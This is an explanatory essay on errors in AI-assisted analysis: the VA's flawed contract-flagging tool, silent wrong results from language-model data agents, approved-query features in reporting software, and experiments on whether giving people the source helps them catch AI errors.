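Lavingia acknowledged that the code had flaws and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values and no contract ended "without human review". He gave the staff a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top and left the decisions to others. In WKAR's *Former DOGE engineer shares his experience working for the cost-cutting unit* (2025), an NPR interview, he also said that the agencies were in charge of the cuts.

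The VA defended the tool as "a commonsense precedent". Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before any decision. According to ProPublica, he later added that the reviewers included the career specialists responsible for each contract. Those specialists were the right people to ask, but how many errors they could catch depended on how much time they had and whether anyone listened to them.

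The most detailed evidence about this is from before the tool existed. Bureaucracy Times, citing the inspector general's review, reports that on 21 February 2025 officials received 1,049 contract actions (a contract can include several separate orders) to review, get approved and report back on in less than 11 hours. A single office would have had to review 95 an hour. Several offices shared the work, so the real time per contract is unknown, but some of them did not finish. One director told the inspector general that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. Staff also described having a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email from this period limited each justification to 255 characters, which is hardly enough to explain what would happen if, for example, a contract to maintain patient lifts ended.

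On 3 March the VA announced it was cancelling 585 contracts. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* quotes the department as saying that career experts "were given the option to stop a cancellation" if they thought it would harm veterans. They stopped some, but apparently late. The VA's secretary, Doug Collins, wrote to a senator that the department had "rapidly reversed and restored contracted services" after hearing from its specialists, including those in radiation safety and suicide prevention. This suggests that the specialists could recognise a bad cancellation, and that officials had not consulted them properly beforehand.

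There is less evidence about the weeks when Lavingia's list was in use. The inspector general counted at least 47 orders between February and June to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts. Some of the lists contained the same action twice, and the VA had no database to track these actions until April. So the pressure on staff probably continued, but it isn't clear how long they had to review the tool's recommendations or whether they saw the model's reasons. The VA also lost many of the people best able to do such reviews. Its contracting staff fell from 3,050 in April to 2,588 in November, according to GAO's 2026 report.

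### What happened to the contracts

ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the munchable list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and another was for analysing blood samples for a VA study. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), the reporters read flagged contracts, looked up their status on public contracting websites, and then tried to find people who knew what each contract did.

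Two dozen is a minimum, and it doesn't show that the tool caused any of the cancellations. The VA had announced the 585 cancellations two weeks before Lavingia arrived, so some of the contracts the tool flagged could already have been among them. Staff might also have cancelled flagged contracts for other reasons.

Two senators asked the inspector general to investigate in June 2025. Their letter, published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, asked about the use of AI and named Lavingia. The resulting report found that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions it examined (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). They were worth about $1.1 billion in total, though the VA had first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). The terminations generally complied with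 the requirements for ending a contract (Heckman, 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*), but that doesn't show whether officials chose the right contracts to end. VA officials said that the terminations had "no negative impact". Bureaucracy Times' account of the report includes no finding about the AI tool.

The VA's lists of terminated contracts are poor evidence of the tool's effect. In July 2025 the department told Congress that it had terminated or was terminating 1,667 contracts. The inspector general found that the true number was 366, and that most of the others were supply orders that had ended normally, including some for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. One official said that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine describe a hospital chaplain near Denver who died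 in January 2025, aged 85. Four months later, the VA reported the end of his contract as a termination, and DOGE listed it among its savings.

The VA sent Congress a corrected list in April 2026, but the inspector general did not audit it. A better estimate of the tool's effect would count how many of the 435 confirmed terminations were on Lavingia's list and were first proposed by officials after 18 March 2025. That count would be the most terminations the tool could have prompted.

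## Why do AI data-analysis tools return wrong numbers without warning?

Unlike the VA's model, which copied its numbers out of contracts, a data agent calculates them. It is a program in which a language model writes database queries, runs them and describes the results, so that a manager can type a question about sales or support tickets and get a number back. The database does the arithmetic and almost never gets it wrong. Most errors occur because the query adds up the wrong records or divides by the wrong number, and the database returns the result in the same form as it would for a correct query.

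### From a question to a number

A database stores data in tables, and a query is a set of instructions, usually written in SQL, for selecting and combining rows from those tables. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* describes how one commercial product, Genie, writes queries. Its model receives the user's question, the names and descriptions of tables and columns, some sample values, and notes and example queries from the people who set the tool up. The model writes a query, the database runs it, and Genie returns the results with the query. For harder questions, Genie can run several queries and write a report from the results.

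If a query names a column that doesn't exist, the database stops with an error message. But the database never receives the user's question, so it can't detect when a query answers a different question.

Suppose a manager asks which region earned the most on average from each active customer last quarter, leaving out trial accounts. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) uses this question to show how many choices a query involves. The table below combines the paper's examples of wrong choices with a few others. A query with any of these mistakes would still run without an error.

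| Choice | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Source | The query uses a table of signed orders instead of payments |
| Filter | Trial accounts stay in |
| Join (matching rows across tables) | The query matches customers to payments by name, so two customers with the same name get each other's payments |
| Grouping | The query groups customers by sales office instead of by their own region |
| Time window | The query uses the calendar quarter instead of the company's financial quarter |
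| Denominator | The query divides by the number of payments instead of the number of customers |

Some of these mistakes change the result only slightly, which makes them harder to notice. If the company's financial year starts in February and the manager asks about last quarter in mid-November, the manager means August to October. The last calendar quarter is July to September, so two of the three months are the same and the totals will probably be close.

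Meaning can also change when the model turns the result into prose. Dutta and Moharir give the example of an explanation that mentions leaving out trial accounts even though the query included them. A reader who checks the explanation but not the query would become more confident in a wrong number.

### A believable wrong answer

Here are invented figures for the manager's question. All the accounts are active, and trial accounts pay nothing.

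| Region | Revenue | Paying customers | Trial accounts | Revenue per paying customer | Revenue per account, with trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $48,000 | 40 | 40 | $1,200 | $600 |
| South | $50,000 | 50 | 5 | $1,000 | $909 |
| West | $81,000 | 90 | 10 | $900 | $810 |

The right answer is the North, at $1,200. A query without the trial filter returns the South, at $909, and a query that adds up revenue instead of averaging it returns the West. The $909 wouldn't look odd even to someone who knows that customers pay about $1,000 a quarter. But a sales manager who knew that the North was running a big free-trial offer, or that its customers tend to buy the expensive plan, would wonder why the North wasn't first.

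A wrong query can also give the right answer by luck. If the North had only 5 trial accounts, the query without the filter would calculate $1,067 for it, which is still the highest of the three regions. An engineer who tested the tool by comparing its answer with the correct region would conclude that it worked. The error would change the answer the first time the North ran a large trial offer.

Even a query that follows the question word for word can return a wrong number. The customer table might have a status column that changes from "active" to "closed" only when someone formally closes an account. Customers who stopped buying two years ago would still count as active and lower the average spending per active customer. The column's name and values don't show this, and the people who maintain the accounts are the most likely to know it.

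Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, ran into a real case of an unclear definition while testing two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on small files. When asked for the average delivery time, the model returned 2.6 days, measured from the day a parcel shipped. The average was 6.09 days when measured from the day the customer ordered. Rosidi treats the longer figure as the only right one because a customer's wait starts at checkout, but a company comparing couriers would need the shorter one. Either average covers at most 22 of the 40 orders, because the other 18 hadn't shipped.

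Another file had four rows of sales for one region in 2012, with three different values, and no query could determine which was correct. Rosidi also asked the model to verify everything in its own answers. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion, and in another it changed a right answer to a wrong one. This was an informal test on three files, but it is a reason not to rely on a model to check its own definitions.

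### Checking queries as they run

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count of silent errors. The researchers ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three public test sets: 104 KramaBench questions about collections of files from fields such as archaeology and law, 500 DA-Code data-processing tasks, and 450 DABStep questions about financial data. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure. It delivered nothing on only 84 tasks.

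In one task, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the two tables without specifying which rows matched, so the database paired every row of one with every row of the other and returned 25 rows instead of five. Anyone who looked at the table could see the problem without knowing the subject. But agents often create such tables as an intermediate step, and if this one had then averaged the 25 rows, the user would have received only the average.

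Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to catch errors like this one. It first catalogues the files, recording what each contains and whether the program has read all of it or only part. It then picks out the files and passages that seem relevant to the question. The agent must then do its work using eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. For a query, it must name the input and output tables. RADAR records what it observes at each step, including column names, row counts and the values in inspected columns.

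Before a query runs, RADAR compares it with this record. For example, if the agent asks for rows where the country is "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and returns those two values so that the agent can correct it. RADAR does this check only when it has a complete list of the column's distinct values, and when there are few enough of them to list in full. If the agent has seen only the first few rows, RADAR skips the check because the value may appear in a later row.

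RADAR also rejects a join between two multi-row tables if the agent gives no rule for pairing their rows, unless the agent explicitly asks for every combination. That check stopped the 25-row table. When a query with a filter or a join returns no rows, RADAR sends the agent diagnostic information but lets it decide what to do, since an empty result can be correct. Queries whose structure is too unusual for the checks run unchecked.

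With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289 and missing results from 84 to 24. The table shows silent errors as a share of the tasks where each system delivered a result. The bracketed counts for each error type are approximate because they come from multiplying out the published percentages.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a result | 970 | 1,030 |
| All silent errors | 41.8% (405) | 28.1% (289) |
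| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% (171) | 15.6% (161) |
| Wrong transformation, such as a bad join | 12.4% (120) | 3.7% (38) |
| Other types | 11.8% (114) | 8.8% (90) |

Transformation errors fell by about 80, but scope or selection errors fell by only about 10. Scope or selection errors made up 42% of DS-STAR's silent errors and 56% of RADAR's.

The likely reason is that RADAR checks for conflicts between a query and the data, and a query with the wrong scope often has none. A query that fails to exclude trial accounts still uses real columns, real values and a proper join. The manager's question mentioned trial accounts, so a more careful model could catch the omission. But the support company's query for March cancellations fits both the question and the dates in the table. RADAR would need a record of the import to reject it, and only the support team has that record.

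Having the agent look at the data before starting reduced silent errors at least as much as the checks did. When Yan and colleagues switched the checks off, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they kept the checks but gave the agent only basic information about the files at the start, silent errors rose to 409, about the same as DS-STAR's total.

These counts all come from runs with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On KramaBench, switching to GPT-5.6 Luna raised the scores only slightly, from 0.484 to 0.530 for DS-STAR and from 0.723 to 0.738 for RADAR. Human experts scored 0.768. Yan and colleagues classified the failures of both their own system and its rival, and assigned each silent error to one category. They examined only runs that scored zero, so the counts leave out partly wrong results that earned some credit.

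### Right answers from wrong calculations

RADAR's designers started from the problem of wrong answers. Dutta and Moharir also worry about answers that are right by luck, like the one from the query that left trial accounts in. They argue that an evaluation should check both the answer and its trace, the record of the queries, filters, joins and other steps that produced it.

The proposed "execution contract" is a short structured record that an agent writes before or alongside its query. For the revenue question, the sample contract describes the population as active non-trial customers. It also lists the tables, the filters, the column that links customers to payments, the grouping column, the numerator and denominator, and the order of the steps. A program can then check whether the query contains the trial filter and joins on customer number instead of name. A sales manager who can't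 read SQL could probably follow most of the contract too, though the study didn't test this.

The sample contract still leaves open whether to count active customers who bought nothing last quarter, so someone has to decide. An ordinary join keeps only customers with a matching payment, so it would drop these customers from the denominator. If 20 of the South's 50 paying customers bought nothing, dropping them would raise its average from $1,000 to $1,667, above the North's.

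Dutta and Moharir measure lucky answers as the share of correct answers whose trace fails the check. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a test set with a reference query for each question. The model wrote SQL under three prompts. A program then compared the joins, filters, groupings and calculations in each query with those in the reference.

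| What the model wrote | Correct answers | Correct answers with a failed trace | All traces that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL only | 20 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 39 of 100 |
| A summary of the steps, then SQL | 22 of 100 | 13 of 22 | 43 of 100 |
| A contract, then SQL | 24 of 100 | 11 of 24 | 40 of 100 |

About half of the correct answers had a trace that failed, but there were so few correct answers that the true rates could be very different. For 11 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31.5% to 76.9%. The intervals for the three prompts overlap, so the study doesn't show that writing a contract first helps. Dutta and Moharir also point out that the model was far less accurate than systems built for this test. A stronger model might get fewer answers right by luck.

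The checking program can also reject a good query. One query might find the region with the highest average by sorting the regions and taking the first, while another finds the maximum and then looks up its region. Both are correct, but a program that checks for a sort may mark the second as a failure. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their figures mix real mismatches with queries the program couldn't confirm, and they didn't have anyone separate the two.

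The program also passed many traces that gave the wrong result. With the SQL-only prompt, 30 of the 39 traces that passed were wrong, and with the other two prompts, 34 and 27 wrong traces passed. Some of those questions may have had more than one reasonable interpretation. The program may also have missed errors, since it checks for problems such as a missing filter but apparently not for a filter with the wrong value. Either way, an engineer shouldn't treat a passed trace as a sign that the number is right.

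Dutta and Moharir also recommend that an agent commit to its calculation before it sees any values in the data, so that it can't adjust the plan to produce a plausible result. They didn't test this, and they allow exceptions for exploring unfamiliar data. Yan and colleagues' agent made many more silent errors without an early look at the files, which suggests that the exceptions would have to be common. A sensible compromise might be to let the agent inspect the source data first but have it write down its calculation before it sees the answer.

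### How analysts checked AI calculations in 2023

The most detailed observations of people checking AI data analyses involve an earlier generation of tools. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 22 professionals with data analysis experience reviewed the output of OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a 2023 tool that wrote and ran Python code. The participants all worked at one large software company, in jobs ranging from software engineer to finance manager. They could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error.

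The errors were real ones that the tool had made, and most concerned the meaning of the data or the question:

- Asked for the top-rated Nivea products, it selected the brand "Nivea" and missed "Nivea Men".
- Asked how many items bought in November customers had returned, it added up the units instead of counting the different products.
- Asked which hotels had dropped in a ranking since 2021, it read a column named "2021" as the hotel's rank that year, when the column only held a flag.

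RADAR's check on filter values would not have stopped the first of these errors, because "Nivea" is a real value in the column. One analyst caught it by looking through the data table and seeing the other brand.

In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts first read the AI's explanation or code to see whether its steps made sense. They often turned to the data only after something made them suspicious. This order can be a problem when each step is reasonable but the data don't mean what the AI assumed. One analyst reviewing the November returns used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then approved the wrong result because it matched.

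General knowledge sometimes helped analysts notice errors. In one task, the AI had counted rows of bookings as if each were a flight. One analyst thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and investigated. Another doubted the same analysis at first, but compared the explanation and code with the data and decided that the result looked more or less correct. A third, working on a list of Bollywood films, noticed that it included *Jurassic World*.

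The analysts also found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. In the hotel task, its explanation included the assumption that the "2021" column held that year's rank, which led two of the analysts to the mistake.

Like the volunteers in the DocWrangler study, the analysts didn't know the datasets beforehand and had to learn about them as they worked. But they had more help than an engineer usually gets. Gu and colleagues gave them a description of every column and a fuller statement of the goal than the AI had received, and alerted them to possible errors with a practice task that contained one. The study describes how people check, but doesn't report how often they catch errors. Measuring that requires controlled experiments on readers who have the source.

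### Definitions and queries that someone approves in advance

The companies that make the main reporting products try to prevent these errors by having people who know the business define its terms before anyone asks a question. Microsoft's *Prepare a semantic model for AI* warns that without this preparation, Copilot, the AI assistant in its Power BI reporting software, might misinterpret business terms or use the wrong measures. A semantic model is a layer of definitions on top of the raw tables that records what the columns mean, how the tables fit together and how to calculate each measure.

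Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality* gives examples of such definitions. An author can define "high-value orders" as orders above $10,000, or "win rate" as the number of sales won divided by all sales opportunities, and Genie then applies the stored SQL exactly as written. An author can also note, for example, that the financial year starts in February. At the support company, the coordinator could store a definition of cancellation requests that excludes the imported backlog, and questions about cancellations in March would then return 300.

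One approved query can supply a definition for many other questions. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* describes how the company's software can take an approved query about last month's active users, extract its definition of "active", and suggest that definition as a reusable filter.

All three products also store approved answers to particular questions. Snowflake introduced this feature in Cortex Analyst, its tool for turning questions into SQL. Snowflake (2026) now recommends using it through a newer product, Cortex Agents, which keeps the same definitions and approved queries.

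| Product | What a person approves | When the tool uses it | What happens to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power BI Copilot | A chart, with phrases that trigger it | The question matches a phrase in wording or meaning | Copilot generates a new answer |
| Databricks Genie | A query with blanks for values such as a date, or a stored function | The question matches the approved one | Genie writes a new query, with similar examples as a guide |
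| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | A question paired with a query | The question is similar to the approved one | The model writes a new query from the stored definitions |

The range of questions an approved answer covers depends on the product. Microsoft's *Prepare your data for AI* gives the example of a chart with the trigger phrase "Snowboard sales by month". A question about snowboard sales in October will bring up the chart, but one about monthly sales of ski bibs won't. When Copilot finds a match, it shows a checkmark and the phrase it matched. In Genie's chat mode, the "verified answer" label appears only if the tool used the exact text of an approved query or an approved function. If the model adapts an approved query to a similar question, the new query may contain a mistake that the original didn't have.

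For anything else, the user relies on an ordinary data agent, though usually one with better definitions. In 2025, Snowflake introduced a *Routing Mode* for Cortex Analyst that uses the stored definitions first and falls back to standard SQL when needed. Genie can ask a follow-up question when it can't produce an answer. In its original 2024 design, Snowflake described a step that rejects ambiguous questions such as "What was the best product last year?" when there are several ways to measure "best" in the data. But a tool can't reject an ambiguous question that looks clear, such as "How many cancellation requests did we get in March?"

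Databricks is also testing a feature called Inspect, in which the model writes small extra queries to check its filters, date ranges and joins, then chooses between the original query and an improved one. This should catch some mistakes, but it still depends on the model identifying the correct filter.

So the main warning a user gets about an unapproved answer is a missing label. In an earlier version of its documentation, Databricks noted that non-technical users might not be able to interpret the SQL or judge whether the answer was correct. Those users have the greatest need to notice whether the label is there. The approved set of queries tends to cover common questions best. Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views* explains that the software proposes new queries for approval when people often ask similar questions, so the set is likely to leave out unusual ones.

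Even when the label appears, it doesn't cover everything on the screen. Copilot places an unapproved AI-written summary next to the approved chart. The chart can also have a narrower scope than the question. If its author saved it with a filter for the Northwest region, users can't override the filter, and someone who asks about sales in general could receive only Northwest sales. Copilot lists the filters behind an answer, so users can check for this.

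The label is also only as reliable as the approver's knowledge, and the software checks only permissions. In Databricks, anyone with permission to edit a Genie agent can add an approved query. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a procedure in which a person asks a question, inspects the AI's query and its results, and saves the query as verified if it works as expected. The fields for who verified the query and when are optional. The engineer who built the ticket report could follow this procedure for March cancellations, see a sensible query and a count of 900, and save the query. The tool would then use her query to help answer similar questions.

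Approvals can also go out of date. When someone corrects a chart in a Power BI report, the approved copy that Copilot uses doesn't change, so the old version keeps its checkmark until somebody replaces it. Changes in the data are harder to keep up with because no one edits the chart or query. If the support coordinator had approved a query in January that counted cancellations by ticket date, she would have been right. In March, after the import, the same query would have returned 900 and still carried her approval.

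## Does giving people the source make errors visible?

A reader who doubts a summary can check it against the source, and many AI tools make this easier by supplying links, excerpts or an explanation of the answer. Several recent experiments tested whether this help lets people catch more errors. Most participants knew little about the material, much like an engineer reviewing summaries of unfamiliar data.

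### Whole article, short passages or an AI explanation

The most direct comparison comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 US adults online and gave them three popular-science articles about threatened animals, one of them the capercaillie, a large grouse found in Scotland. They chose specific topics so that participants would have to rely on the material supplied. An AI model had extracted five answers from each article: the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

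The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write a plausible wrong version of each and used the wrong versions for about 30% of the answers. The capercaillie article reported that feeding predators elsewhere reduced nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong version reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

Each participant belonged to one of three groups of 54. The first group could open and search the whole article. The second saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third saw only an explanation written by the model.

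| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time per right judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | about 11% | about 9% | about 21% |

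The last three rows are calculations from the published averages and assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. In the article group, for example, accuracy was 14.2 points higher than acceptance. Both measures include the correct answers that people accepted, but accuracy also includes the wrong answers they rejected, while acceptance includes the wrong answers they accepted. The 14.2 points are therefore the difference between the rejected and accepted wrong answers. Since the two add up to 30% of all answers, the rejected ones were 22.1% and the accepted ones 7.9%, which means the group rejected 74% of the wrong answers.

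The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, although the explanation group caught far fewer errors than the other two. Most answers were correct, and the explanation group accepted nearly all of those. If 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored about 95% despite missing more than twice as many errors as the article group, which would have scored about 90%. Anyone testing a review process should therefore measure the catch rate separately from overall accuracy.

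### Why the explanations misled people

The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, whether or not it was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer instead, and they kept those objections. But they told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", so people had reason to treat the explanation as an independent check when it was usually an argument for the answer. A user who asks a chatbot why its answer is right makes much the same request as the researchers did.

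Irons and colleagues connect the result to older research on automation. People generally do better when a machine gathers information for them, but they become less engaged and miss more errors when it also recommends a decision. Unlike the explanations, the passages left the decision to the reader. People in the explanation group trusted their explanations no more than the others trusted the article or the passages, but they rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group.

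Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. The groups were about equally accurate on single facts (the location and the technology). Everyone did worse on lists and summaries, where the article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. The passage group fell in between and accepted fewer of these answers than the article group. Irons and colleagues, who treat this analysis as exploratory, suggest that people rejected what they couldn't fully confirm.

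That suggestion makes sense, because a study's location usually appears in one sentence, while a list of threats may draw on paragraphs throughout an article. A reader with three paragraphs can't tell whether an unconfirmed threat is false or just appears elsewhere. Passages are probably also a poor way to find omissions, because the software picked paragraphs that resembled the answer. If the answer had left out a threat, the passages might well have left it out too. The experiment didn't test this, since all its wrong answers contained false statements.

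The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, so professionals might behave differently. The researchers also excluded responses from people who had barely opened the supporting material. The catch rates therefore describe people who looked at that material, which many users don't do.

### Sources that people have to open themselves

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and got half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither.

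| What came with the answer | Wrong answers that people rejected | Correct answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 79.9% |

As in the CSIRO experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Links helped people tell them apart, but only modestly, in part because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they opened a link, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't open them. That difference may be partly due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't.

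Even people who opened a link accepted most of the wrong answers, although the pages were real, relevant and generally accurate. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Participants therefore often started with a belief that matched Theta's wrong answer. An engineer can likewise miss an error in a summary when it matches what she already expects.

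People could have caught some of the errors without opening anything, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with a self-contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions made some people suspicious, but they still accepted most of the answers. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, and with only three of them, the particular questions could account for some of the difference.

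In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people questions with AI answers that were correct, slightly wrong or badly wrong. One slightly wrong answer about swallowing chewing gum correctly explained that gum usually passes through the body, then added that it "can often form a blockage". The badly wrong version said that the gum wraps itself around the organs and causes fits of laughter. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results without having to click, and a third ran a search themselves. The table shows how accurate they thought the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

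| Answer | No search results | Google results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of wrong answers by a similar amount. Although about nine in ten searches included a correct answer, people still rated slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale. This is partly reasonable, because much of the content in those answers was true. People were also less confident in these ratings than in their ratings of badly wrong answers.

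### Errors planted in a summary

These experiments used short answers to separate questions. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to ordinary work. They asked 77 people, most of them young adults from two universities, to summarise a 700-word article about sneezing within 15 minutes, with the article on one side of the screen and a chatbot on the other. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include 11 small errors in its summary and to stick to them if challenged. One error was that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of particulates.

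The researchers counted how many of the errors remained in each person's finished summary and compared the counts with logs of mouse and keyboard use. People who left few errors tended to scroll through the article first, with pauses that suggest reading, and then edit particular words in the chatbot's text. People who left many tended to scroll quickly and paste long blocks of text. One of them described the process: "After a rough review, the summary content is basically consistent with the article."

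This description was accurate, since most of the chatbot's summary matched the article. But a rough review is unlikely to reveal one changed noun. The study doesn't show that reading the article first caused people to catch more errors, since careful people may do both. A participant who wrote a shorter summary could also drop an error without noticing it, which makes the count less reliable.

In a separate task, ranking survival equipment, some people doubted the chatbot's answers but asked the chatbot about their doubts. One participant reported explaining the disagreement to it, "and it convinced me". Asking the model again is a poor substitute for opening the source, especially if the model repeats its error with a new justification.

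In the studies, access to original material helped people catch errors, while in the two that tested explanations, the explanations made people accept more wrong answers. How much the original material helped varied widely. People given passages in the CSIRO experiment caught about 81% of the wrong answers, while people given links by Kim and colleagues caught 32%. The CSIRO participants had the relevant text in front of them and had been told to judge each answer against it. Kim and colleagues' participants had to decide to open a web page and then find the right part of it, and the questions were ones that people tend to get wrong. An engineer whose tool shows a link under each summary is probably closer to the situation Kim and colleagues tested.

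The results for correct answers are less consistent. Links made people accept more correct answers, but short passages apparently made them reject more of these answers than they did with the whole article. In Nahar and colleagues' study, ratings of correct answers rose only among people who ran their own search. Reviewers who are given excerpts will therefore probably reject some correct answers.

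### Calling a summary faithful when most of it is

Someone who compares every sentence of a summary with the source still has to judge the summary as a whole. Researchers commonly count a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined whether people who label summaries apply this strict rule.

Suppose a summary of support tickets has three sentences. The first gives the correct number of tickets, the second names the wrong complaint as the most common, and the third gives the correct average reply time. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, the scores are 1, 0 and 1. The strict rule takes the minimum, which is 0, so the summary is unfaithful. The mean is 0.67, and a reader who goes by her overall impression may well call the summary faithful. With one error in 20 sentences, the minimum is still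 0, but the mean is 0.95.

The researchers used four existing test sets that give each summary a single label. They had five fairly small language models score every sentence, then checked whether the labels correlated more strongly with the minimum or the mean of each summary's sentence scores. If people apply the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate more strongly. The mean did better with all five models on two of the test sets, and with three of the five on the other two.

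They also looked for specific mistakes by finding summaries labelled faithful in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. One of the researchers then checked flagged sentences from up to 25 of these summaries per test set against the source.

| Test set | Main contents | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
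| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | Mostly answers to questions | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | Summaries of reports, papers, news and meetings | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | News summaries | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The two highest shares, from AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, are the weakest evidence of how people judge summaries. AggreFact-Other contains few summaries, and the software that divided its texts into sentences often produced fragments with no checkable claim. HaluEval assumed that existing news summaries were faithful and labeled them that way without having a person compare them with their articles, although some contain leftover website text such as links to other stories. The remaining shares, 2% and 7%, represent 15 and 11 summaries.

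Model mistakes can distort the comparison of minimum and mean. If a model wrongly flags one sentence, the minimum for the whole summary drops to 0 while the mean falls only a little, so the minimum can look like a poor match for the human labels. Zhang and colleagues calculated that their method could tolerate mistakes on up to 17.5% of sentences in AggreFact-CNN. They estimated from only 25 summaries that the models misjudged 12 to 16% of sentences, and the margin of error for every model extends past the 17.5% limit.

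The search flagged an error only when all five models agreed, so it missed any error that even one of them did not detect. The true shares of mislabelled summaries could be higher than the search found.

A smaller check within single sentences provides better evidence about careful readers. Here people had labelled each sentence separately, which leaves less room for a general impression. The researchers split the approved sentences into smaller claims, and all five models found an unsupported claim in 13.9% of the approved sentences in one collection and 9.8% in another. Manual review of ten flagged sentences from each confirmed four and five of them. The confirmed errors included these:

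- A sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386, but the source was about Resolution 21-0386.
- A sentence reported that sales-tax collection had increased by 40%. The source gave the current level as 40%, compared with 32% a year earlier.
- A sentence stated that a city would provide land for housing, when the source reported only a recommendation to approve the terms.

Anyone who can read a table could catch the first two errors by looking up the number. The third is an overgeneralisation that a city official would probably notice sooner than an outsider.

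The pattern called "averaging bias" could appear because people see an error and forgive it, as the name suggests, or because they miss it. A reader who overlooks half of all unsupported sentences will approve many summaries with one error and few with five, so her labels will also resemble an average. Clearer instructions should help if reviewers are forgiving errors, but if they are missing them, a form with a separate verdict for each claim is more likely to help, because reviewers have to look for each claim in the source. The software can then apply the strict rule to those verdicts.

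### Errors that the source confirms

In the CSIRO and sneezing experiments, the researchers made the errors by changing what the source said. A participant who found the right sentence and understood it could see the mistake without knowing about grouse or sneezing. So for fabrications and altered details, access to the source can largely make up for a lack of knowledge, as long as the reader opens it and checks one claim at a time.

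Giving people the source helps less with overgeneralisations and omissions, which also take some knowledge of the subject to recognise. None of these experiments measured how many omissions people notice.

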